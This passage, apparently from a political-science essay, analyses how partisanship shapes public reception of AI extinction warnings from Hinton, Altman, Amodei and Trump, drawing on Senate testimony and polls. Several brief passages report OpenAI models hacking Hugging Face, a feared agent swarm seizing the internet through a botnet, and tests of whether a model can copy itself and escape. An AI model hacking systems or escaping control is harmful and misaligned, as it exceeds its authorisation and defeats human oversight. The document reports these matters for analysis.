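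Bengio's approach probably limits his reach. A long technical report reaches officials and journalists, but few voters will read it, and no poll seems to measure how many Americans have heard of Bengio either. Hinton's vivid phrases get him onto television. If both men persuade the same share of the people who hear them, Hinton will persuade many more, even if he loses quite a few Republicans.

On October 13, 2026, the day the Guardian interview came out, Hinton and Bengio both joined about 400 scientists in signing an open letter. It called for an international body to set containment standards for AI models capable of hacking and to record containment failures. Constantin's article for a technology site covered the letter near the top and Trump later, but the headlines at Common Dreams and Alternet that day were about the "senile felon".

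## Sam Altman's Senate testimony and the trust placed in AI executives

Hinton left Google so that he could warn about AI without considering how this affected the company. Sam Altman warns about AI while running OpenAI, which makes his motives easier to suspect. He has given money to politicians in both parties, so his own party is harder to identify than Musk's. He has testified to the Senate under both Democratic and Republican control, and the transcripts record what he said each time and how senators replied.

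### Asking for a license in May 2023

On May 16, 2023, less than six months after ChatGPT came out, Altman testified before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee chaired by Blumenthal, with Hawley as its senior Republican. The other witnesses were Christina Montgomery of IBM and Gary Marcus, the New York University professor whose CNBC interview the Existential Risk Observatory had tested a month earlier.

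Blumenthal read out a sentence Altman had written years before, which called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. He suggested that Altman might have had jobs in mind, and Altman replied optimistically about jobs. Marcus pointed out that Altman's worst fear was not unemployment and that he had not said what it was. Altman then said he feared that the industry would "cause significant harm to the world", and added that "if this technology goes wrong, it can go quite wrong", according to the official transcript, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024).

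A senator leading a hearing on AI thought a warning about the end of humanity was about unemployment, even though he had the sentence in front of him. Altman did little to correct him. If ordinary viewers misunderstood the warning in the same way, party loyalty was not the reason.

When John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, asked each witness for two or three rules, Altman proposed a new agency that would license any AI effort above a certain level of capability and could revoke the license. He also wanted audits by independent experts and safety tests, such as a test of whether a model can copy itself and escape onto the internet. He told another senator that the ability to manipulate people's beliefs or to help create new biological agents might be a good threshold for needing a license. Smaller companies and researchers would face lighter rules.

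Most Democrats liked Altman's testimony. Dick Durbin of Illinois, who chaired the full committee, called the hearing historic and said he could not recall large companies coming to "plead with us to regulate them." Cory Booker of New Jersey called Altman "a bit of a unicorn" and praised his values. Peter Welch of Vermont said Congress absolutely had to create an agency.

Republicans were more divided. Lindsey Graham of South Carolina agreed that a license was the simplest solution and told Altman he was on the right track. Kennedy did not endorse Altman's plan, although he had assumed in his question that a "berserk wing" of the AI community might kill everyone. Hawley objected that companies usually end up controlling the agencies that regulate them, and preferred to let people sue. Blumenthal, a Democrat, similarly worried that AI companies would "run circles around" any agency without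 enough money and scientists, so the disagreement over the remedy did not simply follow party lines.

Graham, a conservative Republican, was much harder on Montgomery, who said the country did not need a new agency, than on Altman, who had asked for more regulation.

### Opposing prior approval in May 2025

Altman testified again on May 8, 2025, this time to the Senate Commerce Committee, which Cruz chaired. Cruz opened by blaming heavy regulation for Europe's weak technology industry and criticizing Biden's executive order on AI. Later he asked how harmful it would be if the United States created a "heavy handed prior approval" process like Europe's. Altman replied, "I think that would be disastrous", according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Winning the AI Race* (2025).

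A license to develop or release a model is a form of prior approval. Cruz may have meant something broader than the license Altman asked for in 2023, but Altman did not say the most capable models should be an exception.

| | May 2023 | May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Chair | Richard Blumenthal, Democrat | Ted Cruz, Republican |
| The danger | AI could "go quite wrong" | AI will create "new risk areas", but the good will far outweigh the bad |
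| Approval before release | Wanted licenses for the most capable models | "Disastrous" |
| Other rules | Safety tests and independent audits | One "light touch" federal framework |
| When AI might match people in many fields | Possibly a long time, he was not sure | During Trump's time in office |

The last row is the most awkward for Altman because he had become confident that human-level AI was only a few years away, yet he sounded less alarmed about it. His prepared statement devoted one short paragraph to safety and far more space to investment, falling costs and the need for American leadership.

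Altman's position relative to the other witnesses had also changed. In 2023 he wanted more regulation than IBM did. In 2025 Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, asked whether the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology needed to set standards for AI. The three other executives, from Microsoft, the chipmaker AMD and the data center company CoreWeave, said yes. Altman said, "I do not think we need it", though he added that it could be helpful.

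Lima-Strong (2025), in *Transcript*, called the hearing "a notable shift in posture" for leaders such as Altman. The shift was partial, since Altman had already told Welch in 2023 that badly designed rules could let China move ahead, and in 2025 he told Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, that self-regulation was not enough. He said some policy was good, but he had become more afraid of it going too far as he "learned more about how the world works".

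### What a friendly hearing is worth

Altman faced "largely friendly and deferential lawmakers" in 2025, according to *Sam Altman urges lawmakers against regulations that could ‘slow down’ U.S* (Goldman, 2025). Tim Sheehy, a Montana Republican, worried about Skynet, the AI that tries to exterminate humanity in the *Terminator* films, but said he would sleep better because these executives were "behind the wheel". When Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, asked how a patchwork of state laws would affect American competitiveness, Altman said it would be "quite bad".

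Democrats were friendly too. Cantwell said it was a proud moment for the Pacific Northwest to have Altman there. Schatz said he didn't think anyone on his side was proposing European-style approval. Amy Klobuchar of Minnesota came closest to raising the larger danger when she quoted columnist David Brooks, who had written that nobody could know whether AI was leading to heaven or hell. She then asked whether rules should focus on the riskiest uses, and Altman agreed.

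Many of the senators had practical reasons to be nice to Altman. OpenAI was building an enormous data center in Abilene, Texas, Cruz's home state. John Curtis, a Utah Republican, asked what would attract a similar project to Utah. Eric Schmitt, a Missouri Republican, promoted more investment in St. Louis, where Altman grew up. A politician can want a data center without believing what Altman has said about the end of humanity, and not believing it may make wanting one easier.

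None of this shows that voters were persuaded. Few people watch committee hearings, and nobody appears to have surveyed voters before and after either hearing. Even in the Senate, the warm reception of 2023 had little effect, since Congress did not create the agency. Senators can pass a cue on to their voters, as Cruz did when he repeated Musk's estimate on television. But a Republican voter would most likely have picked up from the 2025 hearing the message that the United States has to beat China.

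### Money for both parties

For years, Altman donated mainly to Democrats, including $200,000 in 2023 to a fund for Biden's reelection. In December 2024, he said he would give $1 million of his own money to Trump's inauguration. On January 21, 2025, the day after Trump took office, he joined Trump and the heads of Oracle and SoftBank at the White House to announce Stargate, a plan to invest $500 billion in American data centers. That July, he wrote that he felt politically homeless and complained that the Democrats had moved away from his views.

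These signals are weaker than Musk's. Altman has not campaigned for Trump. Amazon and Meta also gave $1 million each to the inauguration, so a Democrat could see Altman's gift as a business decision to stay on good terms with a new government. When Tammy Duckworth, an Illinois Democrat, attacked Trump and Musk at the 2025 hearing for cutting scientific research, Altman praised the national laboratories and mentioned neither man.

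Altman is also much less famous than Musk. In May 2026, YouGov put his name recognition at 46% and Musk's at 96%. More people have probably heard of Altman since then, because OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in two months later.

The invented numbers from earlier (5 points for the message, plus 2 or minus 6 for the speaker's party) show what mixed signals might do. Suppose 46% of each party have heard of Altman. If all of them see him as Trump's ally, his warning raises belief by 5 + 0.46 × 2 = 5.9 points among Republicans and 5 − 0.46 × 6 = 2.2 among Democrats. Now suppose instead that a third of those who know him think he is on their side, a third think he is on the other side, and a third have no idea. The effect in both parties is then

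5 + 0.46 × (⅓ × 2 − ⅓ × 6) = 4.4 points

If people really do react more strongly against a messenger from the other party than in favor of one from their own, Altman loses a little trust among both Democrats and Republicans, because each party half suspects he belongs to the other, but he doesn't create a gap between them.

### Whether an executive's warning goes against his interest

The case for believing Altman is that his warning seemed to go against his interests. In 2023 he said that his industry could do great harm and asked for an agency with the power to put OpenAI out of business. When Kennedy asked if he made a lot of money, Altman said he earned enough for health insurance and had no equity in the company.

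Under Afrouzi and colleagues' formula, a speaker adds to a message when the speaker is both surprising and reliable. Durbin was plainly surprised. Marcus, a critic of OpenAI, vouched for Altman's reliability, telling the senators that from the next seat, Altman's sincerity about his fears was physically apparent in a way that did not come across on television. That may have helped persuade the people in the room, but voters could see Altman only on a screen.

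Marcus also made much of the case against trusting AI executives. He told the Senate Judiciary Committee that the big technology companies' preferred plan amounted to "Trust us", and asked why anyone should when the sums at stake were so large. He also warned of regulatory capture, in which rules that look strict mainly keep small competitors out. On this view, an executive loses nothing by asking for regulation, and the company may even benefit.

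Altman partly addressed this concern by saying that regulatory pressure should fall on OpenAI, Google and the few other leaders, not on startups. Startups would not need a license at first, but they would have to get one just as they became serious rivals, so a suspicious listener could remain unconvinced. His lack of equity does not settle the matter either, because people who run companies usually want them to win whether or not they own shares.

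His change of position damages his credibility more than any of these arguments. He dropped the request that would have constrained his own company when he faced a committee whose chairman opposed it. Someone who knows about both hearings could conclude that he never meant the first warning, or that he meant it and later told Republicans what they wanted to hear. The second conclusion doesn't make the danger any less real, but it still makes Altman a poor guide to it. His most credible remarks are those that went against the mood of the hearing, as when he told Cruz's committee that self-regulation was not enough.

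Altman acknowledged his commercial motive when he argued in 2025 that the United States had to win with products as well as chips. He admitted he was "talking my book a little bit", an investor's phrase for recommending what one already owns. People may trust an executive more for admitting this, or they may just remember that he has something to sell.

OpenAI has since moved back toward limits. In September 2026, Altman backed Amodei's call for a slowdown. On November 30, he and Greg Brockman, the company's president, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would change over time, and a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. They said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control (*OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, The Next Web,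 November 2026).

Like the license proposed in 2023, the proposal would require a developer to show that it was ready before going further. It would restrain OpenAI, so it arguably goes against the company's interest, but it would also restrain OpenAI's rivals. Anyone who remembers the word "disastrous" may wait to see whether Altman still supports limits when a Senate chairman does not.

There is little evidence of how voters weigh all this. A script that cited Altman, Musk and Amodei did not convince conservatives in the Engagious focus groups, but the firm did not establish whether the executives' commercial motives were the reason. Researchers could run a survey experiment that shows all respondents Altman's 2023 warning, tells a random half about his 2025 answer to Cruz, and then asks everyone separately whether Altman is sincere and whether AI is dangerous.

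### OpenAI's reputation among Republicans and Democrats

The clearest partisan change in the polling concerns Altman's company, OpenAI. The gap between Republicans' and Democrats' ratings of its reputation in the Axios Harris Poll 100 grew from 1 point in 2024 to 12 in 2026, with Republicans rating it higher. Between those polls, Altman donated to Trump's inauguration, announced Stargate at the White House and testified against requiring government approval before AI models are released. These actions may have won over Republicans and lost Democrats, but the timing alone doesn't prove it.

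But Axios reported that the gap also widened for Nvidia, Meta, X and TikTok. John Gerzema, who heads The Harris Poll, said Big Tech had leaned left in the survey for a decade, but all the AI firms except Anthropic had now shifted to the right. Anthropic, whose gap was 1 point, had angered the Trump administration by refusing to lift safeguards against using its models for mass domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons. Companies' relations with the administration therefore seem more likely to have caused the gaps than anything their chief executives have said about extinction. Altman's appearances with Trump may have contributed to OpenAI's gap, but so may the millions of dollars Brockman gave to a pro-Trump political committee in 2025.

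The size of the gap also doesn't show which party's scores changed. Republicans' scores could have risen by 11 points, Democrats' could have fallen by 11, or both could have changed.

Even if Altman caused the whole gap, it would be a poor measure of how many people believe his warnings, because people judge OpenAI largely by its products. In YouGov's ratings from May 2026, 46% of Americans had a good opinion of ChatGPT, but only 11% had a good opinion of Altman. Someone who finds ChatGPT useful for writing emails may rate OpenAI highly without having heard of Altman.

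A bigger problem is that a persuasive warning could lower the score. A Democrat who believes everything Altman has written about the threat to humanity might well think less of OpenAI for building the technology. A Republican who considers the danger pure hype has no such reason to. If many people are like these two, OpenAI's reputation will be worst among the people who most believe Altman's warnings.

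Other answers in the same poll fit this possibility. Republicans, who view OpenAI more favorably than Democrats do, were also less worried about AI. Among Republicans, 44% said their opinion of AI had become more positive in the past year, compared with 35% of Democrats, and 32% expected AI to harm their careers and wages, compared with 40% of Democrats. But these questions were about AI in general and about work, not extinction.

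### How far people trust the executives

Polls about the executives themselves are more relevant, but they also have problems. The August 2026 poll by CNBC and a polling firm, in which young adults distrusted Musk and Altman about equally, also asked about seven other technology leaders. Satya Nadella of Microsoft was the most trusted to act responsibly on AI, at 35%, and Altman came second, according to TechSpot's *These are the tech CEOs young people trust most and least* (2026). The figure for Amodei was 24%.

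Warning people about AI does not seem to have earned these men much trust. Nadella, who rarely talks about extinction, came first, and Amodei, who often talks about catastrophic risks, came seventh. However, many young adults may have said they did not trust Amodei because they did not know who he was. Besides the warnings, the ranking also reflects everything else people know about the companies, such as the Hugging Face break-in. TechSpot does not break down the results by party, so the poll can't show whether young Republicans trust Altman more than young Democrats do.

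On November 13, 2026, YouGov asked Americans a broader question, *How trustworthy, in general, do you rate the leaders* (2026) of major AI companies. The question covers Altman, Musk and Amodei as a group, although their relations with the Trump administration differ widely. The answers also don't distinguish between two opposite reasons for distrust. Some people may think AI executives exaggerate the danger to promote their products, while others think they play it down to avoid regulation. Both groups would call the executives untrustworthy, but only the first has a reason to dismiss a warning from Altman. If Republicans tended to hold one suspicion and Democrats the other, the two parties could report equal distrust despite a large difference in their reasons for it.

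People can distrust technology executives and still believe that AI could be dangerous. In a July 2023 YouGov survey, three in four members of each party saw AI as a possible threat to humanity, and Axios reported that 82% of respondents said they did not trust technology executives to regulate it. If three in four of all respondents saw the threat, at least 57% (82 + 75 − 100) held both views.

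## Dario Amodei's call for a slowdown and President Trump's attack on it

On September 12, 2026, leaders of four competing AI companies publicly agreed that their industry should slow down. Two days later, Trump called fears of AI destroying humanity a hoax. The episode is the closest thing so far to a test of whether a party leader's cue can make Republicans less worried about AI.

### The call and its backers

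Support for a slowdown had been growing since OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face in July. Altman said on a podcast that companies "may have to pace the rate of AI development" to give society time to prepare, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). A few days before Amodei's call, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI, where he had also worked, of "gambling with our lives" (The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*).

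In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. One was recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build its own successors. Amodei thought this had drastically sped up progress since about the summer and could outrun people's ability to control the results. The other was the Hugging Face incident, which did little damage. Amodei worried that in 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm of AI agents that behaved as badly could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

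The essay's plan has three steps. First, each leading company would give outside evaluators access similar to that of employees, to check whether it kept its safety commitments. Anthropic promised to do this whether or not its rivals did. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. They would need government support for this because some forms of coordination are legally difficult. Third, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. The plan does not require companies to stop training models.

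Amodei did not support the six-month pause that Musk and others requested in 2023. He wrote that the models of that time could not act coherently in the world or deceive people in any significant way, so researchers would have had little to do with the extra time. He compared studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. His later call for a slowdown is therefore somewhat surprising, which counts in its favor under Afrouzi and colleagues' formula, but only with people who remember his earlier decision.

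Altman replied the same day that he agreed with Amodei, and Musk wrote "Dario is right" (Brewster, 2026, *'Dario is right'*). Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also agreed that the pace needed to slow (Isaac, 2026, *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development*). Musk was a leading Republican donor, Altman had given to both parties, and Hassabis is British and has no obvious American party. Few other groups of supporters were likely to do better at keeping the warning from looking partisan.

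### How Amodei acquired a political identity

Amodei supported Kamala Harris in 2024, but people who follow politics came to see him as an opponent of the Trump administration because of a dispute over military contracts. In February 2026, the Defense Department demanded the right to use Claude, Anthropic's AI model, for any lawful purpose. Amodei refused to drop restrictions on using it for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Trump called Anthropic a radical left company and ordered federal agencies to stop using its products. The department declared the company a risk to its supply chain, and Anthropic sued.

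The dispute could have made Amodei more credible when he later warned about AI, because refusing a large customer on principle is costly. It could also have made Republicans see his warning as another complaint from an enemy of the president. But either reaction requires people to know who he is, and in early October 83% of Americans were unfamiliar with him, according to Navigator Research, while 6% viewed him favorably and 12% unfavorably. Anthropic's reputation differed by only one point between Democrats and Republicans in the Axios Harris poll.

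With the invented numbers used earlier (5 points for the warning, minus 6 for an out-party speaker), Amodei's name would reduce the warning's effect among Republicans very little. Even if all of the 17% of Republicans who know him regard him as an opponent, the average effect among Republicans is 5 − 0.17 × 6 = 4.0 points. The reduction would be much larger if Republicans first heard about the warning from Trump.

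### Trump's answer

Trump had already taken an unpopular position on AI two weeks earlier, writing on August 31 that communities should reject data centers only "if they want to end up being backwards and poor". *Let data reign* (Axios, 2026) reported unusual frustration and confusion among his followers. Republicans were trying to avoid the subject nine weeks before the midterms, and his party wanted "nothing to do with it", according to the headline of *Trump calls data center opponents ‘backwards and poor’* (Gioino, 2026).

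Trump first responded to Amodei's call by blaming "very negative forces" for exaggerating the danger. By Monday, September 14, he had pushed back against AI safety rules for the third time in three days, according to Scribner (2026), in *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only "guardrail" AI needs*. That day he wrote on Truth Social, his social media platform, that the only guardrail AI needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", according to Schwartz (2026), in *Trump Says AI Doesn’t Need More Guardrails*. He also wrote that there was a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centers, and that only China was happy about it.

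In the afternoon, Trump turned from regulation to the danger itself and called the idea of "AI taking over the World, destroying Humanity" a "HOAX". *Trump Says He Is the Only Guardrail Needed for AI* (Corky, 2026), a post on a discussion site, reproduces the passage from Axios. He compared the idea to claims of Russian election interference and to his own impeachments. Trump was dismissing a more extreme danger than Amodei's example, which was a botnet and a very large repair bill.

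Trump's comparison to the impeachments matters more than his insults because most Republicans already think the impeachments were unfair. He was asking them to judge warnings about AI the same way, though many had no opinion on the subject. A Republican who accepted the comparison would see worry about AI as something Trump's enemies encourage.

However, Trump also wrote in the posts that the government already had "tremendous criminal and regulatory powers" over AI companies (Edelson, 2026, *Battle over AI escalates and Trump attacks those demanding restrictions*). He claimed that his administration had stopped people like Amodei from doing bad things, and that Amodei was now pretending to be a "perfect little angel". A Republican reader could conclude that AI is dangerous but that Trump has it under control.

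Trump also asked why the industry's leaders wanted regulation that could "drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy". He meant this as an argument against regulation, but if regulation could ruin the executives, they would be speaking against their own interest, which would be a reason to believe them.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, took nearly the opposite view. Karpf, who studies political communication at George Washington University, agreed that a commercial race makes AI more dangerous, but noted that Anthropic was winning that race and preparing to sell shares to the public. He thought that taking Amodei seriously should lead people to stop trusting him with so much power. The objection doesn't depend on party, and a Democrat who distrusts large companies could accept it in full and still be as worried about AI as Amodei is.

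### Why the parties had not already divided

When Trump attacked the warnings, the two parties were about equally worried about AI. For *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff surveyed state legislators in late 2021 and early 2022 and studied how AI laws passed in Idaho, Colorado and Illinois. They argue that AI policy started out so bipartisan because politicians had no established party position to follow and could choose how to present each bill. A lawmaker could, for example, present a rule about algorithms as a matter of insurance pricing and avoid the fight that would come with presenting it as a matter of race or policing. They call this "subsystem shopping".

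Jacobson and colleagues identify four things that can turn such an issue partisan: how politicians define the problem, what kind of solution they propose, who takes part in the debate, and which existing area of policy the issue gets attached to. All four were present in September 2026. Trump defined the problem as losing to China, and Amodei as losing control of AI. Amodei wanted outside inspectors and legal limits, whereas Trump said a strong president was enough. The most prominent speakers were technology executives, whom Jacobson and colleagues consider more likely than academics to provoke opposition. Trump also attached the issue to data centers and to his old grievances about being investigated.

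The survey covered only 129 of the 7,355 legislative offices contacted, and both parts of the research mostly predate ChatGPT. The research is also about politicians, and voters could remain united after their representatives divide, at least for a while.

For *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy about automation and AI in late 2024. Some participants read an invented political statement promising that the technology would create jobs, some read one warning that it would destroy them, and some read a balanced one. A control group read none.

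In the control group, 64% wanted politicians to intervene. The pessimistic statement raised the share by 6.7 points and the balanced one raised it by 4.0. The optimistic one lowered it by only 2.6, even though more people could have changed their minds in that direction. This suggests that it is easier to alarm people about AI than to reassure them, which would put Trump at a disadvantage if it also held for extinction risk.

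The statements made people less divided. Initial optimists responded more to the pessimistic statement, and initial pessimists to the optimistic one. Reading the optimistic or balanced statement also made people about 3 points less willing to sign a petition on the subject. Battiston and colleagues conclude that parties have little to gain from campaigning on AI, because it doesn't mobilize voters or divide them into camps.

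But they made up the statements so that nobody would attribute them to a real leader. Their result therefore applies when politicians argue about AI's effect on jobs and listeners have no party cue. Trump's posts supplied that cue and concerned a danger that the study did not cover.

DiGiuseppe and Robison argue in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (February 2026) that the period in which chatbots stood outside party politics "is coming to an end". They point to Trump's complaints about "woke" AI and to the growing political donations of AI companies and their executives. Their experiment shows that an accusation of partisanship can make a source less persuasive when people had thought it fairly neutral.

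The researchers asked 2,144 Americans to discuss with ChatGPT an economic belief that most economists reject. Some participants first read a warning that ChatGPT's training data favored the other party's sources. On a scale from 0 to 4, agreement with the belief fell by 1.20 points among people who read no warning and by 0.93 among those who read this one. A third group also read about Altman's political ties and saw a photograph of him, with Nancy Pelosi for Republicans and with Trump for Democrats. Their agreement fell by 0.86 points, 28% less than among people who read no warning.

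Altman's supposed party added little to the effect of the accusation of bias, and the gap between 0.93 and 0.86 could easily be due to chance. Even with the stronger warning, the chatbot kept most of its persuasive effect. If Trump's attack on Amodei worked the same way, it would have weakened Amodei's warning among Republicans without canceling it. But a chatbot explaining rent control is very different from an executive predicting catastrophe, and the participants talked with the chatbot, while few people will ever talk with Amodei.

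### Why a president's word should count for more on a new issue

In Zaller's model, people answer a pollster from the considerations they happen to remember, so a new one matters more to somebody who has few. Suppose a Republican remembers three things about AI risk, two of them worrying, and answers by drawing one at random. The chance of a worried answer is 67%. After hearing Trump call the danger a hoax, they have four considerations, and the chance falls to 50%. If they instead remembered 20 things about another issue, 14 of which favored one side, a contrary remark from Trump would lower the chance of an answer favoring that side only from 70% (14 of 20) to 67% (14 of 21).

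Republicans also had no settled party position on AI for Trump to depart from, so party loyalty gave them no reason to resist him. The prediction is therefore that Republicans' worry will fall noticeably after September 14, while Democrats' worry will stay the same or rise.

Republicans also heard from other prominent figures in their party. Musk had backed Amodei and was still well liked among Republicans. In October, Navigator Research found that the share who viewed him favorably was 31 points higher than the share who viewed him unfavorably. Cruz had just repeated Musk's estimate on television, and Hawley was still pressing for a vote on his AI bill. A party sends a weaker cue when its best-known figures disagree than when its leaders agree, as they did in Cohen's welfare experiment.

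### Republicans one and two days later

*Trump and AI* (2026) gives the results of an online poll of 1,007 likely voters taken on September 15 and 16. The margin of error is 4 points for the whole sample and probably 5 or more for Republicans alone.

| Answer, September 15–16 | Democrats | Republicans | Independents |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Own priority for AI:** safety | 80% | 73% | 77% |
| Innovation | 10% | 18% | 10% |
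| Not sure | 11% | 10% | 14% |
| **Trump's handling of AI policy:** approve | 4% | 40% | 15% |
| Disapprove | 86% | 18% | 50% |
| Not sure | 10% | 42% | 36% |
| **Trump's priority for AI:** innovation | 63% | 42% | 60% |
| Safety | 3% | 28% | 9% |
| Not sure | 34% | 30% | 32% |

Republicans chose safety over innovation as their own priority by about four to one, right after Trump had called safety fears a hoax. The results are easy to misread because the pollster listed safety first when asking about people's own priority and innovation first when asking about Trump's.

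This is weaker evidence against the prediction than it seems. Few people want to vote against "safety", which covers scams, harm to children and unreliable products as well as loss of control. A Republican could agree with Trump that AI will not destroy humanity and still choose safety. The results also show only how Republicans felt after Trump's posts. If 85% of them would have chosen safety a week earlier, the posts had a large effect.

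No earlier poll seems to have asked the question in the same words, so partisan gaps from before the attack allow only a rough comparison. The parties differed by one point in the University of Wisconsin–Madison survey on whether AI is risky for society, and by five points in YouGov's survey on whether it is advancing too quickly. The seven-point gap on safety is slightly larger than both, but a difference that small could easily come from the wording or from sampling error.

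### What a comparison over time can show

Only Navigator Research asked the same question before and after the summer and reported Republicans' answers separately. The question was whether people have a favorable view of AI.

| Republicans' view of AI | Favorable | Unfavorable | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 55% | 38% | +17 |
| September 2026 | 47% | 48% | −1 |
| October 1–5, 2026 | 54% | 39% | +15 |

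Republicans seem, at first sight, to have followed a party cue. They had turned against AI by September, Trump told them that the fears were a hoax, and by October they liked it again. Between September and October, the difference between favorable and unfavorable views rose by 16 points among Republicans, compared with 10 among all Americans. If Republicans made up about 40% of the sample, the rise among everyone else was about 6 points (0.4 × 16 + 0.6 × 6 = 10).

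Everyone else's rise shows roughly how Republicans' views would have changed without a cue aimed at them. If the other 60% became 6 points more positive for reasons unrelated to party, Trump could account for at most about 10 of the Republicans' 16 points. With 1,000 people in each survey, that 10-point estimate would have a margin of error of about 17 points, so the true effect could be zero.

Another problem is that Navigator Research's report does not give the exact dates of the September survey. If interviewers finished before September 14, the rise could include the effect of Trump's posts. If they started afterwards, Republicans viewed AI least favorably just after he defended it, and something else must have improved their opinion. This may have been the summit he held with technology executives in the following weeks, where he said that AI companies should regulate themselves. He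 also signed an executive order that renamed AI "Super Intelligence", but 59% of Americans had heard little or nothing about it.

September may simply have been an unusually bad month for AI. In the same week as Amodei's essay, Coxon resigned and Anthropic disclosed that people had used Claude in attempts to make biological weapons. Opinions that fall after frightening news often recover once coverage fades. The October figures are almost the same as those from the previous December, which is consistent with a temporary scare.

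Comparing Republicans with Democrats removes the effect of news that moves both parties equally. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 74% of Democrats and 73% of Republicans put safety first in August. Suppose also that the events of early September raised both figures by 6 points, and that Trump's attack then lowered the Republican figure by 6. A poll in late September would find 80% of Democrats and 73% of Republicans, the same as the real poll. Someone looking only at Republicans would conclude that nothing had happened, but the gap between the parties would have grown by 6 points, the full effect of the attack.

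Even that comparison is unreliable if an event affects the parties differently. Democrats may have become more worried because Trump told them not to be, which would widen the gap without any Republicans changing their minds. Both parties were also campaigning for the midterms, and Republican candidates in some districts were distancing themselves from data centers. A monthly survey cannot separate the effect of Trump's posts from any of this. Researchers would need daily interviews to look for a sudden change in opinion on September 14, rather than at some point between Labor Day and October.

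In AP-NORC's October poll, 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast (Bull, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). This figure covers the whole country, but it makes a collapse in Republican concern unlikely. If 40% of respondents were Republicans and only 40% of them gave that answer, 80% of everyone else would have had to give it for the total to reach 64%. A smaller decline among Republicans would easily fit the result.

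### Whether Republicans rejected the cue or missed it

One reading of the September poll is that Republicans heard Trump and disagreed with him. They had disagreed with him on data centers two weeks earlier, and families worried about their electricity bills or their children's chatbots have their own evidence to weigh against Trump's post. In the poll, 73% of Republicans put safety first and 42% thought Trump put innovation first, so at least 15% (73 + 42 − 100) knowingly differed from him.

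The other reading is that Trump's message had not reached most Republicans. Only 42% of them said that he put innovation first, although he had spent three days attacking AI safety rules. The same share had no opinion on his handling of AI, whereas none were unsure about his overall job performance, which 77% approved of. Conservative media had begun to spread the message. Kovacs (2026), in *‘Deviants’ foul play’*, repeated Trump's comparison with Russia and the impeachments in a headline for the right-wing site WorldNetDaily on the day he made it. But people who read that site, or Truth Social, follow politics far more closely than the average Republican voter.

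The 28% of Republicans who said Trump put safety first fit either reading. They may have missed his posts and assumed that a president they like agrees with them. Or they may have read the posts, believed his claim that he is the only guardrail AI needs, and concluded that safety was his priority.

I'd put more weight on the second reading for September, because so many Republicans were unsure about Trump's policy, but it becomes less convincing with time. By early October, he had held a summit on the subject and the press had covered the dispute for weeks. Yet Navigator Research found that 44% of Americans still trusted neither party on AI or were unsure, compared with 20% on immigration.

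The pollster could partly answer the question with the responses it already has, by comparing how many Republicans put safety first among those who knew that Trump favored innovation and those who did not. Based on the published totals, the share among those who knew could be anywhere from 36% to 100%. A figure near 73% would mean that knowing Trump's position made little difference, while a figure near 40% would suggest that his position does persuade Republicans once they learn it. This would still be weaker evidence than an experiment, because Republicans who follow the news might have differed from the rest anyway.

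Asking the same questions again would show whether the cue has spread, but Republicans who answer now may be reacting to Amodei's newer proposals as well as to what Trump wrote in September. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, proposed principles for AI legislation and described voluntary actions that Anthropic had taken toward them.

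## Steve Bannon, Bernie Sanders and Pope Leo XIV as warners with their own followings

If every warner puts off part of the public, campaigners can recruit several and have each persuade the people who already trust that warner. The Future of Life Institute has tried this twice on a large scale, with an October 2025 statement on superintelligence signed by people on the left and the right, and a September 2026 conference where Sanders and Bannon both spoke. Pope Leo already has followers in both parties.

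### The superintelligence statement

The signatories call for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". In *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition on Superintelligence*, Hardin (2026) defines superintelligence as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. Stuart Russell, who signed, said the statement was not a ban in the usual sense, only a demand for adequate safety measures. The statement still goes further than Amodei's later plan, which would let companies keep training models. It also leaves open who would enforce the prohibition and who would decide that scientists agree.

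The best-known signatories on the right of the call for a superintelligence ban were Bannon and Glenn Beck, a talk show host who co-founded the conservative company Blaze Media. Another signatory, the evangelical leader Johnnie Moore, was one of Trump's earliest supporters and advisers, according to Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*. Susan Rice, Obama's national security adviser, also signed, as did Prince Harry, his wife Meghan, and Mike Mullen, a retired admiral who chaired the Joint Chiefs of Staff under George W. Bush and Obama. Hinton, Bengio and several Nobel laureates gave the call scientific authority.

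The institute released a poll on the same day. Thirty percent of American adults thought superhuman AI should never be developed, and another 34% thought it should wait until someone had confirmed that it was safe and controllable. Seventy-three percent supported strong regulation, and 5% favored unregulated development. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, concluded that 95% of Americans "don't want a race to superintelligence". That overstates the result, because it counts the 22% who chose neither option, and a person can want strict rules and still want the United States to get there first. The published figures show how popular the demand is, but not whether the signatures made it more popular.

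### How readers might take a mixed list

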